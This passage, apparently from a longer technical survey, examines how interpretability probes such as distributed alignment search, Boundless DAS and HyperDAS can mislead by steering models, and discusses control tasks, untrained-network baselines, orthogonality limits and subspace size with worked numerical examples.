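Researchers could allow only orthogonal maps if every concept occupied a linear subspace, but a model might encode concepts in other ways. For example, it might use the length of a two-number activation for one concept and its direction for another. Take the base activation (1, 0), with length 1, and the counterfactual activation (0, 3), with length 3. Swapping only the length should give (3, 0). Swapping along the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead gives (2, 1), which has a length of about 2.2 and a different direction from the base.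 No single fixed direction works for all pairs of activations, and swapping the whole plane transfers both concepts. DAS would therefore miss the length concept, while a simple non-linear map from ordinary coordinates to length and angle would isolate it.

Some real networks represent variables non-linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction encoded the symbol, and its magnitude encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. However, Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, but that circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace, which an orthogonal map can isolate. Limiting the map to linear functions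 may therefore exclude few causal variables in language models, although this evidence is partly circular, because most searches for causal variables in these models have used linear maps.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small example of the opposite problem, in which a circuit for the pair-comparison task computes two bits. The first, d₁, is 1 if the first pair matches. The second, d₂, is the final answer, which the circuit computes in one step from all four objects. The circuit outputs a copy of d₂, so d₁ has no effect on the output.

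Now apply the map

(d₁, d₂) → (d₁, d₁ ↔ d₂)

where ↔ gives 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 otherwise. The map is invertible, and its second coordinate turns out to be 1 exactly when the second pair matches. In these coordinates, the circuit appears to check each pair separately and then compare the results.

The circuit still appears to follow the two-step algorithm under an interchange intervention. If the first pair matches and the second doesn't, the bits are (1, 0) and the new coordinates are also (1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with that of an input whose first pair doesn't match gives (0, 0), which the inverse map turns into the bits (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, as the algorithm predicts when neither pair matches. But it changes only because the inverse map rewrote d₂, which is the answer. The map has carried out the last step of the algorithm, which the circuit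 never performs on these two bits.

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A tight limit can miss concepts that the model uses, while a loose one can find concepts that it doesn't. IIA alone isn't enough to determine where the limit should be.

Even maps much less expressive than a deep RevNet carry this risk. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that adding a general linear map to a rotation made spurious causal pathways more likely. In one test, the subject's gender came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Linear maps can also find false features, as a later section explains. Still, *Parasite Features* recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, because a failed linear search doesn't rule out a non-linear representation.

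### Several explanations for one small network

A tight limit on the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual criteria, a property they call identifiability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to search every group of neurons for the intermediate steps of a candidate algorithm.

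The search covered two algorithms, each of which builds XOR from simpler logic gates in a different way. It found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. These mappings used groups of individual neurons without rotation, so they correspond to the most restricted class of alignment map. At least here, the ambiguity didn't come from an overly flexible φ.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less unused capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

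They considered using simplicity as a tie-breaker but doubted that it would be enough. Rejecting a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron seems arbitrary, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept any of the 159 mappings. It matters more for someone looking for a faithful feature, because the mappings differ on what the network computes and where. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that even exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under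 corresponding interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

### Whether a trivial alignment still counts as an implementation

Philosophers had raised a similar problem long before. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever their states can be matched, as simple accounts of computation imply, then almost any system qualifies. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because it holds even when causal requirements are added.

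They accept the conclusion. In their view, a network does implement an algorithm under any invertible map, however contrived, because the map gives real control over the network. A researcher can change one variable at a time and get the output that the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. People usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, so a good explanation should help predict this.

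Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the same method should work when one pair shows arrows instead of faces. Likewise, an alignment that reflects how a network works should carry over to new kinds of input, whereas a lookup table has no entries for them. They think this partly justifies the preference for linear maps. In one study they cite, variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison that switched to Turkish lira. They expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system and the task.

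This reply seems right about what makes an alignment useful. But if nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm, we learn almost nothing from the claim that a network implements a particular one until someone tests the map on new inputs. How new the inputs are also matters. The RevNets for Pythia did well on held-out texts with familiar names but failed when the names were new, as a later section describes.

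Geiger, Harding and Icard are also somewhat reassured that the contrived maps are hard to learn, noting that even multi-layer reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn them. RevNets did fail on the hypothesis about copying the first object, but for the equality hypotheses and the Pythia task they learned highly accurate maps even when the target network had random weights.

### Choosing a capacity in practice

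Researchers argued for years about how complex a read-only probe should be. Sutter and colleagues list proposals including tests of how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plots of accuracy against complexity, and probes trained to minimise description length, which counts the length of the probe's description as well as its errors. None of these settled the debate. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. A researcher with good reason to expect a linear representation can use linear maps, and anyone else has to examine the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

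*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps between activations and outputs, in both directions, that cannot make any vector longer. This prevents a map from magnifying a tiny difference between activations, which may have no effect on the network, into a concept. The restriction doesn't make the alignment unique, though.

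*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a score for how well a simple model matches a complex one, and acknowledges that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass. It lists three partial safeguards. The map must assign separate groups of low-level variables to different concepts, a test penalises maps that leave out real causal influences, and some interventions change several variables at once to reveal interactions that single changes would miss. The paper leaves a rule for preferring simpler explanations to future work.

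The Pythia results suggest reporting how much capacity an alignment needs instead of a single IIA value. The 410-million-parameter model had a nearly perfect alignment both before and after it learned the task, so finding one was little evidence that the model had learned it. But the alignment required a deep RevNet before training and only one or two layers afterwards. A curve of IIA against capacity would show this difference, although the researcher would still have to judge how much capacity is too much.

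The capacity measured in such a curve should include everything that helps choose the edit. Standard DAS applies the same rotation to every input. HyperDAS also makes linear edits, but a hypernetwork selects each one, so limiting the form of the edit doesn't limit the capacity of the whole probe.

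## Testing a probe on arbitrary labels and untrained networks

A researcher can also train a probe on labels unrelated to the target model, or on an untrained model, to measure what the probe can learn by itself. A high score in either case must come from something other than the concept the researcher is looking for.

### Random tags for words

The idea of arbitrary labels comes from work on probes that only read activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their data had 45 tags, such as singular noun and past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might become a preposition everywhere. ELMo can't have learned these pairings, which means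 the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Two imaginary probes show how this works. The first ignores context and memorises one tag per word. Out of 100 test words, it might get 94 of the real tags right, failing only on words like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. If all the words appeared in training, it gets all 100 random tags right, so its selectivity is 94 − 100 = −6. The second probe detects only the part of speech and gets 97 real tags right. It can't distinguish "dog" from "cat", so it gives both the same random tag. It might get 30 random tags right, for a selectivity of 97 − 30 = 67.

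Hewitt and Liang's actual probes were in between. The table compares a linear probe with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, which here has one hidden layer. Scores are in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
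| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP memorises far more. Its 0.1-point advantage in accuracy is therefore little evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech non-linearly.

A rank limit of 10 makes a linear probe compress its input to 10 numbers, much as a limit of 10 hidden units does for an MLP. Both limits improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity. Stopping training early had little effect on this task, but training on fewer sentences helped, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to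 learn a rule than to memorise a vocabulary.

Results were worse on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control assigned each word one of three arbitrary rules: always pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The default MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised its selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy to 90.5%. Early stopping also improved the selectivity of MLPs on this task, so a restraint that works on one task may do little on another.

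Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the target model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut for predicting part of speech.

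### Counting effort as well as accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to try many settings to find a selective probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort a probe needs instead. Suppose one person has the activations and their labels, and wants to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99.

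The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the cost of learning has to count too. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it for the next block, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1)

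where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that finds a regularity after a few examples gives a short code. One that has to memorise each word gives a long code, even if it is eventually accurate.

On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the code for the real tags was still shorter (173 kilobits against 302). A version of the method that counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights gave similar results.

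Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measured a probe's accuracy and complexity separately in *Pareto Probing*. They call a probe optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and researchers can compare two representations by the area under their frontiers. One of the paper's measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise training data with shuffled labels.

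They argued that neither simplicity nor accuracy makes sense as a probe's only goal. If only simplicity counts, a representation that gives each word its own number looks better than BERT, because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity. If only accuracy counts, probing becomes the ordinary engineering task of building a good tagger. They also found that labelling single words was too easy to show much difference between BERT and simpler representations, whereas reconstructing the grammar of whole sentences showed a wide gap.

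### Whether a better probe is a better measurement

There is a more basic objection to restraining probes at all. An earlier paper led by Pimentel, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), treats probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much an activation h reduces the uncertainty about a label y. Any probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(y; h) ≥ H(y) − CE

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and CE is the probe's expected cross-entropy. A lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound, so on this view the most accurate probe is best, and limiting a probe's capacity makes the estimate worse.

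This seems correct as a claim about information, but it makes the answer rather uninteresting. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under a weak assumption, the activations contain as much information about the task as the original sentence. An unlimited probe would therefore measure the information in the sentence and reveal nothing about how the model represents it.

The objection is weaker still for an intervention-trained probe, because a stronger probe may reach a lower loss just by steering better.

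Two other criticisms concern the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that random tags make language artificially simple, since "love" is then always a noun or always a verb, and the best model for such a task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Its probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe tested, although other comparisons in the same paper had suggested the opposite. A control score depends not only on the probe but also on how easily it can recognise words from the activations.

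### Controls on more recent models

Researchers still use control tasks for probes that only read a model's hidden states. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the random-tag method to part-of-speech data for African languages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Its probes predict from a hidden state in the model's step-by-step reasoning whether patching that state in will lead to success. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state is.

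The paper therefore uses two controls. One gives every state at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any connection between a label and its individual state. The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they were using more than position.

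This design seems better than copying Hewitt and Liang's labels unchanged, because it targets the most likely shortcut for the task. A control rules out only the shortcuts that also work on its labels, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

### Arbitrary outputs for an intervention-trained probe

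A method like DAS uses the target model's own outputs as labels, so an arbitrary label has to be an arbitrary output. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses this idea to compare seven methods on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its 29 grammatical tasks use pairs of prompts such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which the model should continue with "is" and "are".

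Each method supplies a single direction for interchange interventions, and the researchers measure the effect with a log odds-ratio:

log [ p(y_b)/p(y_c) × p*(y_c)/p*(y_b) ]

Here y_b and y_c are the correct words for the base and counterfactual prompts, p is the model's probability before the edit and p* is its probability after it. Suppose the edit changes the probability of "is" from 0.8 to 0.1 and that of "are" from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratio is 8 × 4 = 32, and its natural logarithm is about 3.5. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the score at the prompt position with the largest effect, then averaged these scores over layers.

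For the control, they replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give". In a task about pronouns, for example, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". DAS then learned a new direction to produce these words, and selectivity was the real score minus the control score. The table shows five of the nine model sizes, with the difference in means between the two classes as a third method:

| Pythia size | Odds: DAS | Odds: linear probe | Odds: difference in means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: linear probe | Selectivity: difference in means |
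|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS has by far the largest effect at every model size. Once the control is subtracted, however, the linear probe has the largest effect in models with 160 million parameters or more, and DAS also falls behind the difference in means in models with 1.4 billion or more. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

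The comparison is somewhat lopsided. Renaming "he" and "she" doesn't change which prompts belong together, so a linear probe should find the same direction as before. Unlike DAS, it can't adapt to the new outputs. The control therefore shows that a single direction trained on outputs can make Pythia produce words unrelated to the prompt's grammar, but it doesn't show that linear probes are good at finding what the model uses.

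The "dog" and "give" control also tests something different from Hewitt and Liang's control. All singular prompts still share one label and all plural prompts share the other, so the probe doesn't need to memorise a label for each word. This control mainly detects steering. To detect overfitting in a large probe like HyperDAS, a researcher could instead assign each city a random country and check whether the probe learns those pairs.

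### Untrained networks

As a different baseline, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS in their original experiments on networks with random weights, which could only guess on the task of comparing pairs. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. More random neurons give the search more accidental structure to exploit. They took the experiment as a check that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure", but the results for large hidden layers make this less reassuring.

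In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned from LLaMA to follow instructions. They used their own method, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions the subspace needs. Alpaca had to answer "yes" if a price was between two given amounts and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. The best-supported hypotheses were that Alpaca checks the price against the lower bound (peak IIA 90%) or against each bound separately (peak IIA 86%).

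Wu and colleagues first replaced the learned rotation with a random one. For the hypothesis with both bounds, IIA at one of the best locations fell from 83% to 53%. This shows that training the probe mattered, but training would also matter for a probe that steers the model.

They then trained Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which almost never output "yes" or "no" without edits. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. The edits made the untrained network output "yes" or "no" without making it distinguish between them. Other edits made it output "dog" or "give". An IIA of nearly 70% on this task can therefore come from steering alone, which casts doubt on the two weaker hypotheses about Alpaca, whose IIAs peaked at 70% and 72%.

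The accuracy of the alignment with the random network fell to 0% when Wu and colleagues changed the prompts or expected outputs, or moved the alignment to a network with a different random seed. Alpaca's alignments held under similar changes to the prompts and outputs. Wu and colleagues attributed the structure in the random network to chance and expected such structure to be more common in very large models. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect on an untrained Pythia-1B, and Sutter and colleagues later reached perfect IIA on untrained Pythia models with more flexible maps.

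An untrained network is still a limited comparison. Training gives a model many mechanisms that a probe can exploit, including ones the model doesn't use for the task in question. A low score on an untrained network doesn't rule out that the probe relies on these unused mechanisms in the trained one.

### Selective probes that still steer

Suppose a model has a direction that makes plural verbs more likely, but uses it only in sentences that begin with "they". In "The authors near the senators", it tracks number in some other way. If the singular and plural versions of that prompt happen to differ slightly along the direction, DAS might learn to swap a component that lies mostly along it. The edit would make "are" more likely, have little effect on "dog" or "give", and fail on an untrained network, which has no such direction. The probe would pass both controls without finding how the model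 tracks number in that prompt.

One of Arora and colleagues' results for the 14-million-parameter Pythia looks like a case of this kind. The model is given "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" or the same text starting with "The", and should continue with "ever" or "never" respectively. It ranked the right word higher only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the whole activation with the counterfactual one had almost no effect, with a log odds-ratio of 0.10. DAS reached 5.50 by changing a single direction, and its selectivity was still 1.13, compared with 0.12 for the linear probe, on a task the model couldn't do. It is hard to see how the DAS direction could carry a distinction that hardly affects the model's answer even when the whole activation is replaced.

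A method that fails a control may also still have found a faithful direction for the real words. DAS learns a separate direction for "dog" and "give", so a high control score shows only that training can produce a false direction. On the two tasks that Arora and colleagues examined closely in Pythia-1B, DAS and the linear probe largely agreed on which positions mattered at each layer. This makes it more likely that DAS was following the model's own computation there, even if it exaggerated the size of the effect.

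## Fixing the probe to an orthogonal subspace

Control tasks and untrained networks can show that a probe is steering the model, but only after the probe has been trained. Standard DAS restricts the edit before training by requiring the alignment map to be orthogonal and swapping only some of the map's coordinates.

### Reading and writing along the same direction

Take any invertible linear map W, and let D = h_c − h_b be the difference between the counterfactual and base activations. To swap one coordinate, the probe measures D along one row of W, which is the read direction w. The inverse map then turns the new coordinate back into an activation by moving along the matching column of W⁻¹, which is the write direction u. The edit is

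h_b → h_b + (w·D)u

Because W⁻¹ undoes W, the two directions must satisfy w·u = 1. This is the only constraint on them, since for any such pair we can choose the remaining rows of W to make it invertible.

The condition w·u = 1 only loosely constrains u. For example, let w = (1, 0.1) and u = (0.1, 9), so that w·u = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and suppose the two runs differ by D = (2, 0). The probe's output is w·D = 2, so the edit adds 2u = (0.2, 18) to the base activation. This changes the second coordinate by 18, even though the two runs don't differ in it.

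The amplification depends on the angle θ between w and u. An edit can be up to 1/cos θ times as long as D. This factor is 1 (no amplification) when w and u are parallel and 2 when they are 60 degrees apart. In the example, the angle is about 84 degrees and the factor is about 9.

If W is orthogonal, its inverse is its transpose, so u = w and both have length one. The edit is then (w·D)w, which cannot be longer than D. In the example, an orthogonal map that reads along (1, 0.1) must also write along it, and the edit shrinks from (0.2, 18) to about (1.98, 0.20).

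The same limit applies when the probe swaps several coordinates, because the edit is then the projection of D onto a subspace. The edited activation always lies on the sphere whose diameter joins the base and counterfactual activations. In the earlier example, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 with the counterfactual (0, 3) turned (1, 0) into (2, 1). The squared distances from (2, 1) to the base and counterfactual are 2 and 8, which add up to 10, the squared length of D.

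Orthogonality limits steering through dormant directions, which real inputs never use. Swapping a dormant coordinate by itself has no effect, but a general linear map can read from an active coordinate and write to the dormant one, as in the example with 18. An orthogonal map can also do this, but only to a limited extent. For example, if the two runs differ by D = (2, 0), reading and writing along (1, 1)/√2 gives the edit (1, 1), which changes the dormant coordinate by 1. Because the edit lies on the sphere, it can move the activation by at most half the length of D along any direction in which the two runs don't differ.

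The orthogonal map in DAS only changes the coordinates in which the swap takes place, so the swap can still change the activation's length. The edited state (2, 1) has length 2.2, while the two original states have lengths 1 and 3. An edited activation can be longer than both originals, but its squared length never exceeds the sum of their squared lengths. Pham and Nguyen argue in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* that adding steering vectors breaks the consistency of activation lengths in language models, and they propose an edit that mimics a rotation instead.

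### Concepts that are not perpendicular

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS with a small network from which an orthogonal map can recover the inputs exactly. The network takes two truth values, coded as 0 or 1, and rotates them by 20 degrees to produce the values of two neurons. It outputs "true" if the neurons sum to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. For the inputs (0, 1) the neurons are (−0.34, 0.94), and for (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28).

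Replacing the first run's first input with the second run's should change the answer to "true". But swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Rotating back by 20 degrees makes each coordinate equal one of the inputs, and swapping the first coordinate then works for every pair. The variables were present before the rotation but didn't line up with individual neurons.

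The rotation works because the network represents its two inputs along perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that a model represents country along (1, 0) and language along (1, 1). A base input with country 0 and language 1 then has the activation (1, 1), and a counterfactual input with country 2 and language 0 has (2, 0). Changing only the base input's country to 2 should give (3, 1).

That edit has length 2, while D = (1, −1) has length 1.4, so no orthogonal map can make the edit, however well it is trained. A general linear map can, with w = (1, −1) and u = (1, 0), the same directions as in the correlated-noise example near the start. Sadeghi and Becker's finding that reading and steering usually favour different directions suggests such cases may be common.

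This may also help explain why none of the five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested in RAVEL could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five swap perpendicular coordinates, either individual neurons or learned directions, so they would have difficulty separating two concepts whose directions meet at an acute angle, even if the model could change one without the other.

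A general linear map could test this, but it would bring back the amplification. If the map separated country from language, the researcher would still need to show that it had not steered the model. A small angle between w and u would help by ruling out large amplification.

### How many dimensions to swap

The number of coordinates the probe swaps, k, also limits the edit. If k is 4,096 in a model like Llama, the probe replaces the entire activation, whatever it has learned. A random subspace with k = 128 contains on average 1/32 of D's squared length, so the edit is about 18% as long as D. Training can find a subspace that contains much more of D.

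Increasing the subspace's dimension, k, gives the probe more free parameters only up to k = 2,048. The number of free parameters, k × (4,096 − k), rises from 507,904 at k = 128 to about 4.2 million at k = 2,048, then falls to zero at k = 4,096. Large subspaces are powerful mainly because they transfer so much of the counterfactual activation.

In standard DAS, the researcher sets k by hand. For an activation with 1,024 components, one would in principle have to train DAS 1,024 times to find the best size. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers instead try a few sizes and may miss real structure. Their Boundless DAS learns a full 4,096 × 4,096 rotation, with 16.8 million entries, and also learns where each variable's block of coordinates begins and ends. The weight of coordinate i for variable j is

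M_j(i) = sigmoid((i − b_j)/β) × sigmoid((b_{j+1} − i)/β)

where b_j and b_{j+1} are the learned boundaries and β is a temperature that falls during training. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Near an upper boundary of 100, with β = 10, coordinate 90 has a weight of about 0.73 and coordinate 110 a weight of about 0.27. With β = 1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0.

During training, each rotated coordinate of the edited activation is a weighted average of its base and counterfactual values. Gradient descent can therefore move the boundaries smoothly, but the edited coordinate may have a value that neither run produced. For testing, Wu and colleagues set all the weights to 0 or 1, much as HyperDAS later did with its token pairs.

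Boundless DAS makes the subspace's size easier to find but doesn't force it to be small. Wu and colleagues' objective contains only the cross-entropy loss, with no penalty on size. Instead, the choice of task discourages an oversized subspace. Suppose Alpaca has to answer "yes" if a price is between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. The base price is 9.50, which passes the lower bound but fails the upper, and the counterfactual price is 3.50, which passes both. Swapping in only the lower-bound result from the counterfactual should leave the answer at "no", while a subspace that also carries the upper-bound result would change it to "yes".

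The plain DAS loss in RAVEL has no such check, and a larger subspace mostly makes it easier to change the answer. Huang and colleagues varied the subspace size from about 1% to 50% of the available dimensions and found that larger subspaces generally had higher Cause scores but lower Iso scores.

Suppose a model encodes the country in coordinates 1 and 2 and the language in coordinates 2 and 3. Swapping only coordinate 1 may not change the country, because coordinate 2 still holds the old value. Swapping coordinates 1 and 2 changes the country reliably but also disturbs the language.

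Multi-task DAS needed only about 4% of the dimensions for its result in RAVEL. Sun and colleagues tried sizes from 32 to 2,048 for HyperDAS and settled on 128, or about 3%. These small sizes are encouraging because they keep much of the counterfactual activation out of the edit. But a 128-dimensional subspace can still hold many directions unrelated to the concept, and a high score doesn't show that the model uses all of them.

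### One matrix for every concept in HyperDAS

HyperDAS needs a subspace for any concept that someone describes in words. A separate matrix for each concept would have 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 entries, and its rows would have to be perpendicular. Sun and colleagues' hypernetwork instead outputs a single vector v with 4,096 numbers, which reflects a matrix R′ that all concepts share:

R = R′H, where H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

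H is a Householder reflection, which reverses the component of a vector along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. For example, if v = (1, −1), H swaps the two coordinates, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the rows of R stay perpendicular for any non-zero v. HyperDAS can therefore learn v by ordinary gradient descent, without a separate step to restore orthogonality.

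A single reflection can represent only a small subset of orthogonal maps. The programming notebook *householder orthogonal* explains that representing any orthogonal map in d dimensions takes d reflections. For Llama, that would be 4,096. *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation* (2024) finds that fine-tuning a model through a chain of reflections is equivalent to a low-rank change, one that acts in only a few directions.

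The HyperDAS formula implies that the subspaces for any two concepts, such as country and language, share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions, though Sun and colleagues do not discuss this. R′ spans a subspace of 128 dimensions, and at least 127 of these are perpendicular to any given v, so the reflection leaves them unchanged. For two concepts with vectors v₁ and v₂, at least 126 dimensions of the original subspace are perpendicular to both vectors and therefore belong to both concepts' subspaces.

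In three dimensions, for example, if R′ is the plane of the x and y axes, the reflection defined by v = (1, 0, −1) swaps x and z, which maps R′ to the plane of the y and z axes. The two planes still share the y axis. So each concept's subspace can have only one direction of its own, and the rest must come from R′.

Swapping the subspace for country also swaps nearly everything in the subspace for language, so it is rather surprising that HyperDAS separates concepts so well. If the shared dimensions strongly affected the country, an edit for language should tend to change the country too, which would lower the Iso score. The shared dimensions may have little effect, with each concept depending mainly on its own direction, but a single direction seems very little for an attribute with as many values as country. HyperDAS might also use the dimensions that differ to cancel unwanted effects, or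 edit different tokens for different concepts.

The hypernetwork could also adapt v to each pair of inputs. It computes v after attending to both runs, so even the same concept can have different subspaces for different cities. This matters because a single reflection can turn D into any other vector of the same length. For any one pair of activations, the choice of v can therefore make the edit a complete replacement or no change. Suppose R′ has the single row (1, 0) and D = (0, 2). With v = (1, 0), the reflected row is (−1, 0), and the edit is zero. With v = (1, −1), the row becomes (0, 1), and the edit is all of D.

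The limit of 126 shared dimensions therefore restricts how much the subspaces can differ, but it restricts individual edits much less. If the mask hides the question, HyperDAS can't use the remaining freedom to switch edits on and off according to the question, but it might still use it to select which part of D to transfer for a particular pair of cities.

What the shared dimensions do also depends on whether R′ is trained. Sun and colleagues call it "fixed" but don't say whether its values change during training. They use the same word for the matrix in DAS, which is trained, so it probably means only that R′ is the same for every concept and input. Training R′ could produce shared dimensions that help with many concepts or at least do little harm. If R′ were random and frozen, the shared dimensions would transfer less than a fifth of D's length in arbitrary directions, and nearly all the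 learning would have to happen in v and the choice of tokens.

Sun and colleagues did look at the vectors v themselves, and found that those for city attributes all pointed in similar directions (they had high cosine similarity), but that vectors for the same attribute formed tighter clusters. They suggest that these clusters may explain how HyperDAS disentangles attributes, by placing them in different subspaces.

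The clusters are weak evidence for this. The hypernetwork receives a different description for each attribute, so its outputs could cluster by attribute even if the differences had no effect on Llama. Similar vectors also produce similar subspaces, which increases the overlap. The vectors for latitude and longitude were especially close, which fits the trouble other methods had separating the two, but their descriptions are also closely related. A more direct test would swap only the 126 shared dimensions, then only the remaining ones, and compare their effects on the answer.

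### How learned directions compare with other coordinates

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares DAS with other ways of choosing coordinates. One of its two tracks tests whether a method can find the variables of a hypothesised algorithm in four models, from GPT-2-small to Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the alternatives learn only a mask that selects coordinates from an existing set. The set can be the model's neurons, its principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation using a few features from a very large set. The last alternative replaces the whole activation.

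The multiple-choice task shows why the choice of coordinates matters. In one question, a box is brown and the right answer is the fourth option, D. The hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the counterfactual question labels its options Q, R, S and T, and the second is correct. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer "B", while swapping in its letter should make the model answer "R".

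The table shows IIA as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The science questions are also multiple-choice, and Mueller and colleagues use the same algorithm for them.

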